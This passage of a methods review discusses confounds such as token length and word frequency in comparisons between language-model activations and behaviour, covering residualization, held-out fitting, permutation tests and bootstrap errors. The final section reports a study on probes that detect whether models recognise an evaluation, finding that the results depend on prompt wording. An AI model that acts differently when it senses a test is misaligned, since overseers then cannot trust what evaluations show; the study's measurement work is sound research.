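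The baseline had three predictors. Two were word similarities from the older models fastText and BERT, which had RSA scores of 0.20 and 0.11 against the activations. The third, a cross-model consensus, was the average similarity of two words in the activations of the other seven models, and it scored 0.74. Schiekiera and colleagues fitted the regressions to pairs from 80% of the words and tested them on pairs from the remaining 20%. They held out words instead of pairs because pairs that share a word are not independent. An appendix repeats the analysis without mean-centering the activations.

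| Average R² on held-out words | Centered | Not centered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Baseline plus both kinds of behavior | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| Difference between these two | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Reported gain from forced choice | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Reported gain from free association | 0.002 | about 0 |

The reported gains from each kind of behavior do not add up to the gain from both. With centering, adding forced choice alone improves predictions more than adding both kinds of behavior, which could happen on held-out data if free association made the predictions slightly worse. Without centering, the gain from adding both is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, which could happen if each makes the other more useful. The averages may also cover different layers or conditions, and Schiekiera and colleagues do not explain the discrepancies. In every version, behavior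 adds between 0.00 and about 0.02 on average, though the gain was as high as 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B when the activations came from words in natural sentences.

Forced choice explains 0.18 alone. If it adds 0.022 to the baseline, roughly seven eighths of what it explains overlaps with the other predictors. This is an estimate, because the RSA and the regression used somewhat different versions of the behavioral data.

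#### What the small gain means

The other seven eighths may reflect word meaning as well as surface features, because the consensus predictor contains whatever the models have in common. That includes both the influence of word frequency and similar representations of word meaning. If all eight models place "doctor" near "nurse" and also treat the two words alike, the consensus predictor captures that agreement. The regression therefore tests only whether a model's behavior helps predict its activations beyond what other models' activations already predict. The gain of about 0.02 is weak evidence that it does, but it doesn't measure how much of the 0.43 would remain after controlling for surface features.

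Schiekiera and colleagues offer further evidence that the behavior is specific to each model. A classifier given a word's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other words identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. With free associations, it reached 58.7%. The classifier never used the models' activations, so its accuracy doesn't show that differences in behavior match differences in geometry. Some of the behavioral differences could come from factors such as how often a model fails to follow the answer format. Even after repeated attempts, Mistral 7B gave valid answers in 86.8% of forced-choice trials, while the other models did so in at least 96%.

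No predictor in the regression explicitly measures length or frequency. The consensus probably captures some of their influence, but not the part specific to one model. For example, a word that is one token for Llama may be two for Mistral, and each word's activation is an average over its tokens. If the number of tokens also affects which words a model chooses, it could account for part of the remaining gain.

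Schiekiera and colleagues examined frequency separately, by dividing the words into thirds by frequency and computing RSA within each third. The scores rise with frequency, and they suggest this is because behavioral measurements are more reliable for common words. Each score comes only from words in the same third, so large frequency differences between words cannot explain it. But frequency still varies within each third, and the three scores don't show how much variance is unique to behavior.

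A researcher could add four matrices to the baseline: the difference and the average of each pair's log frequencies, and the same two quantities for token counts in the model being predicted. Any gain from forced choice that remained would be unique to behavior. Frequency may matter more in this regression than in the RSA because the regression used raw counts instead of the reweighted responses. Reweighting would have let information about the test words into the training data.

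## Removing a surface feature from the activations and checking what remains

A researcher can remove length from the activations, then compute distances or train probes on what remains. Partial RSA and variance partitioning instead adjust for length when the researcher compares distances. Removing length first only works if the removal is thorough, and activations can carry information about length that a simple regression doesn't remove.

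### Three operations that researchers call "regressing out"

Researchers can regress length out of every coordinate of the activations. If *x*ᵢⱼ is coordinate *j* of item *i* and *z*ᵢ is the item's length, they fit one regression per coordinate and keep the errors *e*ᵢⱼ:

$$x_{ij}=a_j+b_j z_i+e_{ij}$$

Among the items used for the fit, the errors have zero correlation with length.

Researchers can instead project out a "length direction". They choose a vector *v* with a norm of 1 and subtract each activation's component along it:

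$$h'=h-(h\cdot v)\,v$$

This formula doesn't use the item's length. It removes everything the model encodes along *v*, including information unrelated to length.

The other option is to residualize a statistic computed from the activations, such as a distance or the straightness of a path, instead of the activations themselves. Partial RSA does this with distances.

The result of projection depends on how the researcher finds the direction to remove. The slopes *b*ⱼ show how the average activation changes as length increases. They usually point in a different direction from the weights of a probe that predicts length from activations. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first equal to length plus content and the second equal to content alone, where length and content are unrelated and each has a variance of 1.

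| Operation | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Highest correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | length + content | content | 0.71 |
| Regress length out of each coordinate | content | content | 0 |
| Project out the slopes, (1, 0) | 0 | content | 0 |
| Project out the probe's weights, (1, −1) | content + length/2 | content + length/2 | 0.45 |

The probe predicts length perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, but after its direction is removed, what remains still has a correlation of 0.45 with length. This happens because the second coordinate is in the probe only to cancel the content in the first. Projecting out the slopes is the better choice because it always brings the correlations to zero in the data used for the fit.

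### Fitting the regression on training items only

A researcher who tests a classifier on held-out items must also exclude those items when fitting the regression that removes the surface feature. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) showed in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that including them can push accuracy below chance.

To see why, suppose a surface feature coincides exactly with the two classes. Regressing it out over all items gives both classes the same average in every coordinate. By chance, one class may still average 0.1 higher in one coordinate among the 90% of items used for training. Since the overall averages are equal, that class must average 0.9 lower among the remaining 10%. The classifier learns the difference in the training items, but that difference is reversed in the test items. In simulated data with no real signal and 1,000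 coordinates, Snoek and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 0%.

They found the same problem in brain scans of 217 people. They predicted gender from brain structure while controlling for brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. When they removed brain size using all participants, performance fell below chance in every analysis of one type of scan and in some analyses of the other. When they estimated the regression on the training participants and applied the same coefficients to the test participants, performance was lower than without the control but still above chance:

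$$x_{ij}^{\text{test, corrected}}=x_{ij}^{\text{test}}-\hat a_j^{\text{train}}-\hat b_j^{\text{train}}z_i^{\text{test}}$$

In the 2019 journal version, they conclude that only this method, of those they tested, appeared to control for confounds properly. They had also tried discarding participants until brain size and gender were almost uncorrelated. This cut the sample to 117 for one type of scan and 131 for the other, but often left performance as high as before or higher. The discarded participants tended to be hard to classify. Anyone who matches prompts on length by discarding some of them should check for the same bias.

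*Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain encodes familiar people and places, used the training-only procedure. The researchers could control for name length when choosing famous names, but not when using the names of people each participant knew, so they regressed name length out of the brain data.

As Snoek and colleagues point out, most RSA studies don't split their data into training and test sets, so they don't have this problem. Studies that use cross-validated distances could have it.

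### Length and jargon in a study of source evaluation

*Trust, but Don't Verify* reports an experiment that projected a length direction out of the activations. The researchers trained a probe to separate sources that described a suitable method from sources that used impressive but unsuitable jargon. Length alone separated the two with an AUC of 0.81. The probe used activations from layer 8 of OLMo 3.1 32B, and the researchers trained it on prompts from one of three domains and tested it on another. The average AUC across the six pairs of domains was 0.92 before the projection and 0.79 after it.

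| Training and test domains | Original AUC | Length direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital to marketing | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Venture capital to public health | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Marketing to venture capital | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Marketing to public health | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Public health to venture capital | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Public health to marketing | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The venture capital results are better evidence than the average of 0.79 that length does not explain the probes' scores. Length was useless for telling the two groups apart in that domain, so it cannot explain why probes trained on other domains scored 0.84 and 0.83 there. The two groups averaged 384 and 379 tokens, so probes trained on venture capital had almost no difference in length to learn from, yet they scored 0.98 and 0.93 in the other domains.

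Those two probes lost about 0.2 when the researchers removed the length direction, which suggests that the projection removed more than length. The projection may also have missed some length information, because the direction came from a regression that predicted length from the activations, like the probe's weights in the two-coordinate example. The 0.79 could therefore be too low or too high.

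The researchers ran a similar test for jargon, measured as the share of words on a list of 39 technical terms. They estimated the jargon direction from the training domain only. The unsuitable descriptions had more jargon than the suitable ones in two domains and less in the third, so a classifier using only jargon averaged an AUC of 0.33 across domains, worse than guessing. Removing the jargon direction raised the activation probe's average from 0.83 to 0.93 in Qwen 32B and lowered it from 0.92 to 0.89 in OLMo. The researchers caution that this removes only one dimension and may miss related features such as sentence count and punctuation.

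### Removing the similarity of the inputs

Instead of one feature such as length, a researcher can remove the similarity of the raw inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, did this when comparing two networks with RSA or centered kernel alignment (CKA). If *K* is a network's similarity matrix and *K*⁰ is the same kind of matrix computed from the inputs, they replace *K* with

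$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K^0_{ij}K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They then compare the adjusted matrices of the two networks.

One demonstration compared two random image-recognition networks, made by adding heavy noise to a trained one. Their first layers had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 photographs, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar photographs. After the adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

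Cui and colleagues also compared 50 networks trained on one set of photographs with a network trained on another. They counted how many pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. In the second of eight blocks of layers, ordinary RSA detected 0% or 28% of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while the adjusted version detected all of them. From the fifth block onward, no version of RSA or CKA detected more than 4%.

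The regression formula has no constant term, which forces the line through zero. For RSA, Cui and colleagues use squared distances, which are never negative, so the residuals can still correlate with the input distances. Adding a constant fixes this. For a language model, the input matrix could be based on shared words or distances between token embeddings. The adjusted score measures only the similarity that the inputs do not predict, so it can leave out similarity that belongs in the comparison, because a model often should treat similar inputs similarly.

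### When residuals and variance partitioning disagree

With ordinary regression on the same data, residualizing the activation distances gives the same result as variance partitioning. In the running example, the part of the activation distances that length does not predict correlates with behavior at 0.10/√0.64, or 0.125. Squaring this correlation gives 0.016, the same unique part that variance partitioning gave.

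The two methods can disagree when researchers use ridge regression. For a single standardized feature and *n* items, a ridge penalty of λ multiplies the slope by *n*/(*n* + λ). With 1,000 items and a penalty of 250, the regression removes only 80% of length's linear effect. Ordinary regression, which has no penalty, is a better choice for one or two surface features.

Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings*, using brain scans of people reading stories. Features describing word meaning predicted activity in the visual cortex, probably because meaning correlated with what was on the screen. Controlling for the letters on the screen removed most of this apparent effect, whichever method they used. When they controlled for 4,028 measures of visual motion instead, they attributed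 the most variance to meaning with ridge residuals, less with ordinary residuals, and the least with variance partitioning. They conclude that researchers using residuals must check that the two sets of features are linearly related.

In their simulations, variance partitioning slightly overestimated the unique part and the residual methods tended to underestimate it. Neither approach was exact.

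### What a linear fit leaves behind

A regression removes only the relationship it can represent. In the example with four messages about cooking and tax, regressing raw token counts out of the activations leaves nothing. Suppose the researcher instead regresses both the activations and the probability of "yes" on the logarithm of the token count. All the activations lie along one line, so a single number describes each residual.

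| Message | Tokens | Activation residual | Behavior residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +3.5 | +0.058 |
| B | 20 | −3.0 | −0.054 |
| C | 40 | −4.5 | −0.066 |
| D | 80 | +4.0 | +0.062 |

Neither set of residuals correlates linearly with log length, but both are high for the shortest and longest messages and low for the two in between. The distances between activation residuals correlate with the distances between behavior residuals at 0.99, so the adjustment has barely changed the score, and length still determines both sets of residuals.

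Researchers can capture such curves by adding more terms to the regression. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* included both age and its square as confounds. Cui and colleagues found that adding higher powers of input similarity made little difference to their regression, except for slight improvements in deeper layers.

Adding curved terms to the regression does not help when length changes how widely activations scatter but not their average. In Mitra and Kumar's simulation, the averaged activations of two 10-token texts are typically 28.6 apart, and those of two 100-token texts are 9.1 apart. The average across texts is the same at both lengths, so regressing length out of the coordinates removes almost nothing. A classifier could still easily recover length from each activation's distance from that average, although a linear probe could not.

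### Adjusting a statistic instead of the activations

Some researchers reduce each item's activations to one number and adjust that number for length. In *SPARK*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) added small amounts of noise to prompts and measured how much the model's internal states changed. In algorithmic problems, the change was smaller for longer prompts, so they regressed its logarithm on the logarithm of prompt length, using a separate set of calibration items. They then built a vector from examples with unusually large changes and added it to the model's activations.

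Qwen3-8B solved 82.4% of MATH-500 problems without this vector. With it, the model solved 83.8% when the examples were selected by raw response and 84.8% when they were selected by length-adjusted response. The last two scores differ by about five problems out of 500, too few to show that the length adjustment helped.

### Do reasoning models take a more direct path on hard problems?

The choice of adjustment matters much more in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026). Models trained to reason usually write more on hard problems. Gjølbye and colleagues asked whether the models' internal states follow a different kind of path on these problems or simply a longer one.

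Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that had ordinary instruction training. The models attempted 500 programming problems from Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems from MATH and 500 logic puzzles from SATBench, five times each. The researchers recorded activations at five layers after every 10 tokens of reasoning. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models.

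Their main statistic is directness, the straight-line distance from the first recorded state to the last, divided by the length of the path between them:

$$D=\frac{\|h_T-h_0\|}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|}$$

A perfectly straight path has a directness of 1.

#### Why long paths are less direct

Suppose each step *s*ₜ has a length of 1 and a random direction, independent of the other steps. After *T* steps the path has a length of *T*. The squared distance from start to finish is

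$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|s_t\|^2+2\sum_{t<u}s_t\cdot s_u$$

The first sum equals *T*. The products of different steps are as likely to be positive as negative, so the second sum averages zero. The distance is therefore about √*T*, and directness is about √*T*/*T*, or 1/√*T*.

If a model's states move randomly, a path of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.10, and one of 400 steps about 0.05. With one recorded state per 10 tokens, these paths cover 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. If a hard problem takes four times as many tokens as an easy one, directness halves even though the states move in the same random way.

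#### The result after adjusting for length

For each model and layer, Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on log token count, then correlated the residuals with difficulty. On Codeforces, this adjustment changed the reasoning models' median correlation from −0.73 to +0.41, and all six models had positive adjusted correlations. The table gives the median adjusted correlations.

| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
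|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| SATBench | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two kinds of model differ clearly only on the programming problems. On the logic puzzles, both have positive correlations, so the effect does not require reasoning training.

#### The answer depends on the form of the adjustment

Gjølbye and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other adjustments. Writing *N* for the number of tokens, they regressed directness on 1/√*N*, regressed log directness on log *N*, and compared problems within bins of similar length. They also applied all four adjustments to curvature variability, which measures how unevenly the path bends. The table shows how closely the model ranking under each alternative matches the ranking under the main adjustment.

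| Alternative adjustment | Directness | Curvature variability |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse square root of length | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| Logarithms of both quantities | −0.003 | +0.95 |
| Length bins | −0.62 | +0.50 |

An agreement of −0.62 means that models with high adjusted correlations under the main method tend to have low ones when compared within length bins. The correlations themselves need not be negative. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and comparison models on Codeforces remains under all four adjustments, though its size varies.

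The disagreement with the log–log form is a serious concern. If directness is proportional to some power of length, log directness is linear in log length, and the log–log regression removes the relationship completely. The main adjustment regresses directness itself on log length, so in that case it leaves a curved dependence on length in the residuals.

Suppose five problems produce purely random paths. Harder problems take more steps, and difficulty has no other effect.

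| Steps | Directness, 1/√*T* | Residual after adjusting for log length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1000 | +0.0040 |
| 1,600 | 0.0250 | −0.0093 |
| 2,500 | 0.0200 | −0.0043 |
| 3,600 | 0.0167 | +0.0005 |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | +0.0091 |

The rank correlation between directness and difficulty is −1 before the adjustment and +0.40 after it. The sign reverses only because the regression has the wrong form.

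Adjusting for 1/√*T* would remove the relationship in this example, but real paths may not be random walks. If the states scatter independently around a fixed center, the distance from start to finish stops growing with *T*, and directness is roughly proportional to 1/*T*. With the same five step counts, the main adjustment again gives +0.40, the inverse square root gives +0.70, and only the log–log form removes the relationship. The first two adjustments both wrongly leave a positive relationship, so agreement between adjustments does not show that either is correct.

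Gjølbye and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. On Codeforces, their directness residuals had little remaining rank correlation with length, whereas the correlation in these five-problem examples is at least 0.40. A U-shaped relationship could still be present, because its rank correlation can be near zero.

Length bins make the fewest assumptions about the form of the relationship, but each bin has fewer problems, so the results are noisier. Among Codeforces problems of similar length, the correlation between curvature variability and difficulty almost disappears for reasoning models. The median correlation was −0.50 with the main adjustment, −0.46 with the inverse square root, −0.25 with the log–log form and −0.02 with length bins, even though Gjølbye and colleagues present curvature variability as the more stable measure. Curvature variability also remained moderately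 related to length after the main adjustment.

These results firmly establish that most of the raw correlation of −0.73 cannot be separated from length. The difference between reasoning and comparison models on Codeforces is reasonably well supported. There is much weaker evidence that harder problems produce *more* direct paths once length is held constant.

#### Difficulty also causes length

Even with the right functional form, +0.41 would not be a corrected version of −0.73, because the two numbers answer different questions. Hard problems make models write more, and longer paths are less direct, so length is a mediator:

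$$\text{difficulty}\rightarrow\text{length}\rightarrow\text{directness}$$

The raw correlation measures how directness changes with difficulty when length can also vary. The adjusted correlation measures this among problems on which the model wrote about the same amount. Among these, the hard problems took fewer tokens than usual for their difficulty, and the easy ones took more. The model may have found a shortcut on a hard problem or repeated its reasoning on an easy one, and either could affect directness.

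The size of the adjusted correlation is also hard to interpret, because Gjølbye and colleagues removed length from directness but not from difficulty. In an ordinary linear analysis, if difficulty and log length correlate at 0.8, the adjusted correlation cannot exceed √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. This maximum is lower for models whose log answer length correlates more strongly with difficulty.

#### Removing a few directions does not change the path

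Gjølbye and colleagues also removed difficulty from the activations of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They trained a linear probe for difficulty, projected out its direction, and repeated this until a new probe explained less than 2% of the variance. This took three rounds on Codeforces and six on MATH.

At the layer they tested, the adjusted correlation between directness and difficulty on Codeforces was 0.4829 before they removed the three directions from which a probe can read difficulty, and 0.4828 after. They conclude that these directions do not produce the geometric effect. But each activation has 3,584 dimensions, and directness depends on distances across all of them. Removing three would change the statistic very little unless those three accounted for much of the movement, so the test was very unlikely to show a change.

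Projecting a length direction out of every state would not stop long paths from being less direct, so a researcher who reports directness has to adjust the directness measure for length.

### Checking that the feature is gone

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against the surface feature. In the four-message example, the plot would show a U shape even though the correlation is zero. If the points are flat on average but spread much more widely for short prompts, distances will still depend on length. For activations with thousands of coordinates, researchers can plot the residuals along their strongest few directions, as well as each residual's norm.

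Researchers should also try to predict the removed feature, such as length, from the residuals. A linear probe will always fail on the items used to fit the removal, because the regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with the feature on those items. The check is therefore informative only on held-out items, and it should include a nonlinear method such as a small neural network. If a probe can still predict length, researchers can test whether its predictions also correlate with behavior. If they do, the remaining length information could account for part of the result.

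Researchers should repeat the main analysis with several functional forms for length, including raw length, log length and narrow length bins. For a positive statistic such as directness, they should also try logarithms of both the statistic and length. They can choose the main form by how accurately it predicts the statistic from length on held-out items, before looking at the correlation with difficulty or behavior. If forms that fit about equally well give correlations with opposite signs, the data do not establish the direction of the effect.

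## Testing significance when every item appears in many pairs

Suppose a researcher compares all 4,950 pairs of 100 prompts and finds a correlation of 0.05 between activation distance and behavior distance after adjusting for length. These pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 99 of them. A single prompt with an unusual activation can produce 99 large distances. The correlation would be 3.5 standard errors from zero only if the pairs were independent, since the standard error of a correlation near zero would then be 1/√4,950, or about 0.014.

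The real standard error depends on how strongly two distances that share an item are correlated. Call this correlation *c*<sub>A</sub> for the activation matrix and *c*<sub>B</sub> for the behavior matrix. Each pair shares an item with 2(*N* − 2) other pairs, and if the two matrices are unrelated, the standard error of the RSA score is approximately

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1+2(N-2)\,c_A c_B}{N(N-1)/2}}$$

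| *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> | Standard error with 100 items | 0.05 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 3.5 |
| 0.224 | 0.047 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 (the maximum) | 0.100 | 0.5 |

The middle row applies when each matrix contains the absolute differences in one normally distributed quantity. In the last row, the 4,950 pairs provide no more information than 100 independent observations would. Social scientists have the same problem with tables of relations between people. *Sensitivity of MRQAP Tests to Collinearity and Autocorrelation Conditions* (Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, 2007) cites earlier work in which ordinary regression on such tables often had a false positive rate above 50%.

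### Shuffling whole items

The usual solution is a permutation test that Nathan Mantel introduced in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. For RSA it has four steps:

1. Compute the score for the real data.
2. Put the items of one matrix in a random order, moving each item's row and column together.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *K* times, and count the number of shuffled scores, *b*, that are at least as high as the real one. The *p*-value is (*b* + 1)/(*K* + 1).

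An unusual prompt still has 99 large distances after the shuffle, but they are now paired with another prompt's behavior. The shuffled scores therefore vary as much as real scores would if the matrices were unrelated. Shuffling the 4,950 entries separately would break up the rows and give the standard error of 0.014 again.

The four messages about cooking and tax have only 24 possible orders, and the real order gives the highest score, so the *p*-value is 1/24, or 0.042. This is significant at the 5% level, even though length determines everything in the example. A permutation test can rule out chance as an explanation but not a confound. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, call beating chance a low bar, because physically very similar stimuli tend to be close together in any representation.

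### Resampling items to get a standard error

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a score would vary with a new set of items. They draw 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and compute the score for the drawn items. They repeat this thousands of times, and the standard deviation of the resulting scores estimates the standard error.

Some items appear more than once in a draw, and an item's distance from its own copy is zero in both matrices. Schütt and colleagues leave such pairs out. With 100 items, these pairs make up only about 1% of the total, but if the average distance in each matrix is five times the standard deviation, including them would raise the correlation between two unrelated matrices from 0 to 0.20.

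In simulations based on an image-recognition network, Schütt and colleagues found that this bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more items and overestimated it with fewer. By default, they divide the score by its bootstrap standard error and use a *t*-test.

### Permutation tests with length held constant

Permutation is harder to justify for a partial correlation. In the running example, length correlates at 0.60 with activation distances and at 0.50 with behavior distances. The null hypothesis is that activations and behavior are unrelated once length is held constant, although both may still depend on length. Shuffling the activation matrix breaks its link with behavior, as intended, but also its link with length.

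The damage depends on which statistic the researcher computes. With all matrices standardized, the regression coefficient for activations is

$$b_{AB\cdot L}=r_{AB\cdot L}\,\frac{\sqrt{1-r_{BL}^2}}{\sqrt{1-r_{AL}^2}}$$

Shuffling the activations raises the denominator from √0.64, or 0.80, to about 1. This makes the shuffled coefficients about 20% too small, so the test gives too many false positives. Shuffling behavior instead raises the numerator from 0.87 to about 1, which makes the shuffled coefficients too large and the test too conservative. The partial correlation does not have this scaling problem.

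Dekker and colleagues checked this with simulated tables of relations among 10 people. When the confound was strong, shuffling the predictor and testing its coefficient almost always gave a false positive. When they tested the *t*-statistic instead, which ranks results in the same order as the partial correlation, all five shuffling methods had false positive rates close to the intended 10% on normally distributed data.

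They recommend shuffling residuals, which preserves more of the confound's influence. In the Freedman–Lane version, a researcher predicts the behavior distances from the length distances, shuffles the rows and columns of the residuals together, and adds them back to the predictions. The new behavior matrix still depends on length but has no other link with activations. The researcher then computes its partial correlation with the activation matrix. Dekker and colleagues introduced double semi-partialing, which shuffles the part of the predictor matrix that the confound does not explain. Both versions gave too many false positives when the data were highly skewed and the confound was strong. Distances are often skewed, so plotting them first is worthwhile.

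#### When the items themselves are related

*Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) makes a more basic criticism that shuffling residuals does not address. Ecologists often ask whether two variables, such as a species' genes and its environment, are still related after accounting for how both vary from place to place. To test this, they hold a matrix of geographic distances constant and run a partial Mantel test, the permutation test for a partial correlation.

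Guillot and Rousset simulated two unrelated variables that each varied smoothly across a map, and recorded them at 50 or 200 sites. When the variation was smoothest, tests at the 5% level gave false positives 25 to 40% of the time with 50 sites and up to 55% with 200. Holding geographic distance constant barely helped. With real elevations from 196 sites in Cameroon and a simulated variable that varied as smoothly as a local parasitic infection, the false positive rate was 27.5%.

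The test fails because nearby sites have similar values, and shuffling scatters those values across the map. The shuffled variable is no longer smooth, so its correlations with the other variable vary too little. Subtracting a straight-line effect of distance leaves most of the smoothness in the residuals. Guillot and Rousset tried four ways of shuffling that Pierre Legendre had compared in 2000, including shuffling residuals, and all four failed to the same extent. The test is valid if, for at least one of the variables, nearby sites are no more similar than distant ones.

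Prompts that share a template or come from the same conversation can resemble one another, as neighboring sites do. Suppose a researcher fills 50 templates with 20 topics each, and the template affects the activations and, for unrelated reasons, the answers. Shuffling the 1,000 prompts individually treats them all as independent, when only the 50 templates are. Adding a matrix that marks pairs from the same template doesn't solve this, because the 400 distances between any two templates still resemble one another. A better test would shuffle whole templates and keep the prompts within each one in order.

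Time series and long texts need a different shuffle. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of brain recordings, rotates one sequence of time windows against the other so that neighboring windows stay together. The number of windows limits the number of possible rotations.

Another option is the jackknife, which recomputes the partial correlation with one item left out at a time and bases a *t*-test on the resulting changes. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) suggests it to avoid the distortions of permutation. For prompts built from templates, the researcher should leave out one template at a time.

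### Shuffling only among items of similar length and frequency

A researcher can also control for length and frequency by shuffling items only within bins where both are similar. This roughly preserves the link between these surface features and both matrices.

Suppose ten messages have 10 tokens and ten have 80, and length alone determines the activations and the answers, so the RSA score is 1. An unrestricted shuffle matches this score only if it keeps messages of the same length together, which has a probability of about 0.00001. Shuffling only among messages of the same length never changes the score, so the restricted test gives a *p*-value of 1, correctly showing no evidence of an effect beyond length.

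He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used this kind of shuffle to study how language models learn to organize their vocabulary. They trained probes to recognize 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals, from the vectors that Pythia-160M uses to score each possible next token, taken at 32 points during training. Common or short words might have distinctive vectors, so they shuffled the category labels among tokens with similar frequency, length, vector norm, spacing and type. As a second control, they replaced each category with random tokens matched on the same properties. By training step 512, 33 of the 35 probes beat the 95th percentile of both controls, and by step 1,000 all of them did.

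They ran 20 shuffles per category, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 1/21, or 0.048. The 95th percentile of 20 values lies between the two highest, so a category with no signal has up to a 2 in 21 chance of exceeding it. About three of the 35 categories might pass each control by chance, far fewer than the 33 that passed both. The result for the whole set is convincing, but a claim about any one category would need more shuffles. Correcting for 35 tests requires a *p*-value of 0.05/35 or less, which takes at least 699 shuffles.

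As in matching, narrower bins control for length better but hold fewer items. Five bins of two items each allow only 32 arrangements.

### Holding out items when something has been fitted

Researchers who fit a regression or a probe before computing a score need to test it on held-out items, as Schiekiera and colleagues did with words. If they hold out 20 of 100 items, the 4,950 pairs fall into three groups, with both items held out, only one, or neither.

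| Pairs | Number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both items in the training set | 3,160 | Fitting |
| Both items held out | 190 | Testing |
| One item in each set | 1,600 | Discarded |

Holding out a random 20% of pairs would give 990 test pairs instead of 190, but nearly every item in them would also appear in the training pairs. The regression could then predict the test pairs well by learning which items are far from everything else.

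Different items can also be too closely related. In the study of word categories, 37% of the test tokens belonging to a category had a variant in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". When He and colleagues kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median accuracy at the end of training fell from 0.874 to 0.841. One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, stayed at chance (0.500) throughout training, so its earlier success came entirely from variants.

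### What plays the role of a subject?

Neuroscientists usually want their results to hold for new people as well as new stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two theories that predicted brain activity equally well across 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with smaller samples of those stimuli. Tests that considered only the variation between people found a difference in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people, instead of the intended 5%. Everyone in an experiment saw the same stimuli, and one theory happened to do better on them. Adding people made the estimate more precise for those stimuli, but not for stimuli in general.

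Rerunning a language model on the same prompts gives the same activations, so it does not provide a new subject. What should vary depends on the claim being tested.

| What the researcher varies | What the result can generalize to |
|---|---|
| Random seed used in training | Other models trained in the same way |
| Wording of the prompt | Other ways of asking the same question |
| Model | Other language models similar to those sampled |

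Models in the same family often share training data and design, so eight models from two families may provide much less evidence than eight unrelated ones.

To generalize to new items and new models together, a researcher can resample both in the bootstrap, but this counts measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for this by combining three variance estimates, from resampling subjects, items and both:

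$$\hat\sigma^2=2\left(\hat\sigma^2_{\text{subjects}}+\hat\sigma^2_{\text{items}}\right)-\hat\sigma^2_{\text{both}}$$

Suppose differences between models contribute 1 unit of variance, the choice of items contributes 4 and noise contributes 2, for a true total of 7. Resampling models gives 1 + 2 = 3, and resampling items gives 4 + 2 = 6. Resampling both counts the noise three times, giving 1 + 4 + 6 = 11. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7. In simulations, the correction was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 items. Most interpretability studies include fewer than 20 models, so their error margins for new models will be rough.

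#### Prompt wording as a sample

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines a common method for measuring whether models recognize a test. Researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, subtract the average for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and measure how well the resulting direction separates 400 other prompts. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six ordinary-use framings, combined them into 36 pairs, and applied every pair to the same task text.

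Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of framings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded either that larger models are better at recognizing tests or that they are worse.

Noël then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the design. The models themselves accounted for 0.8%. The reliability of a comparison between models that uses *k* pairs of framings and *n* sets of items is

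$$\frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m+\sigma^2_{mw}/k+\sigma^2_{mi}/n+\sigma^2_{\text{res}}/(kn)}$$

Here σ²<sub>m</sub> is the variance between models, σ²<sub>mw</sub> measures how much the differences between models depend on the wording, σ²<sub>mi</sub> measures how much they depend on the items, and σ²<sub>res</sub> is the remaining variance.

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One pair of framings, one set of items | 0.018 |
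| One pair of framings, unlimited items | 0.021 |
| Unlimited framings, one set of items | 0.541 |

Adding items hardly improves the reliability, because all of them would use the same framings. Noël calculates that about nine pairs would bring the reliability to 0.80, a conventional standard, but only if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured in the study, adding framings alone could never raise it to 0.80. These estimates rest on four models and are imprecise. In two other model families, the reliability with one pair was also far below 0.80.

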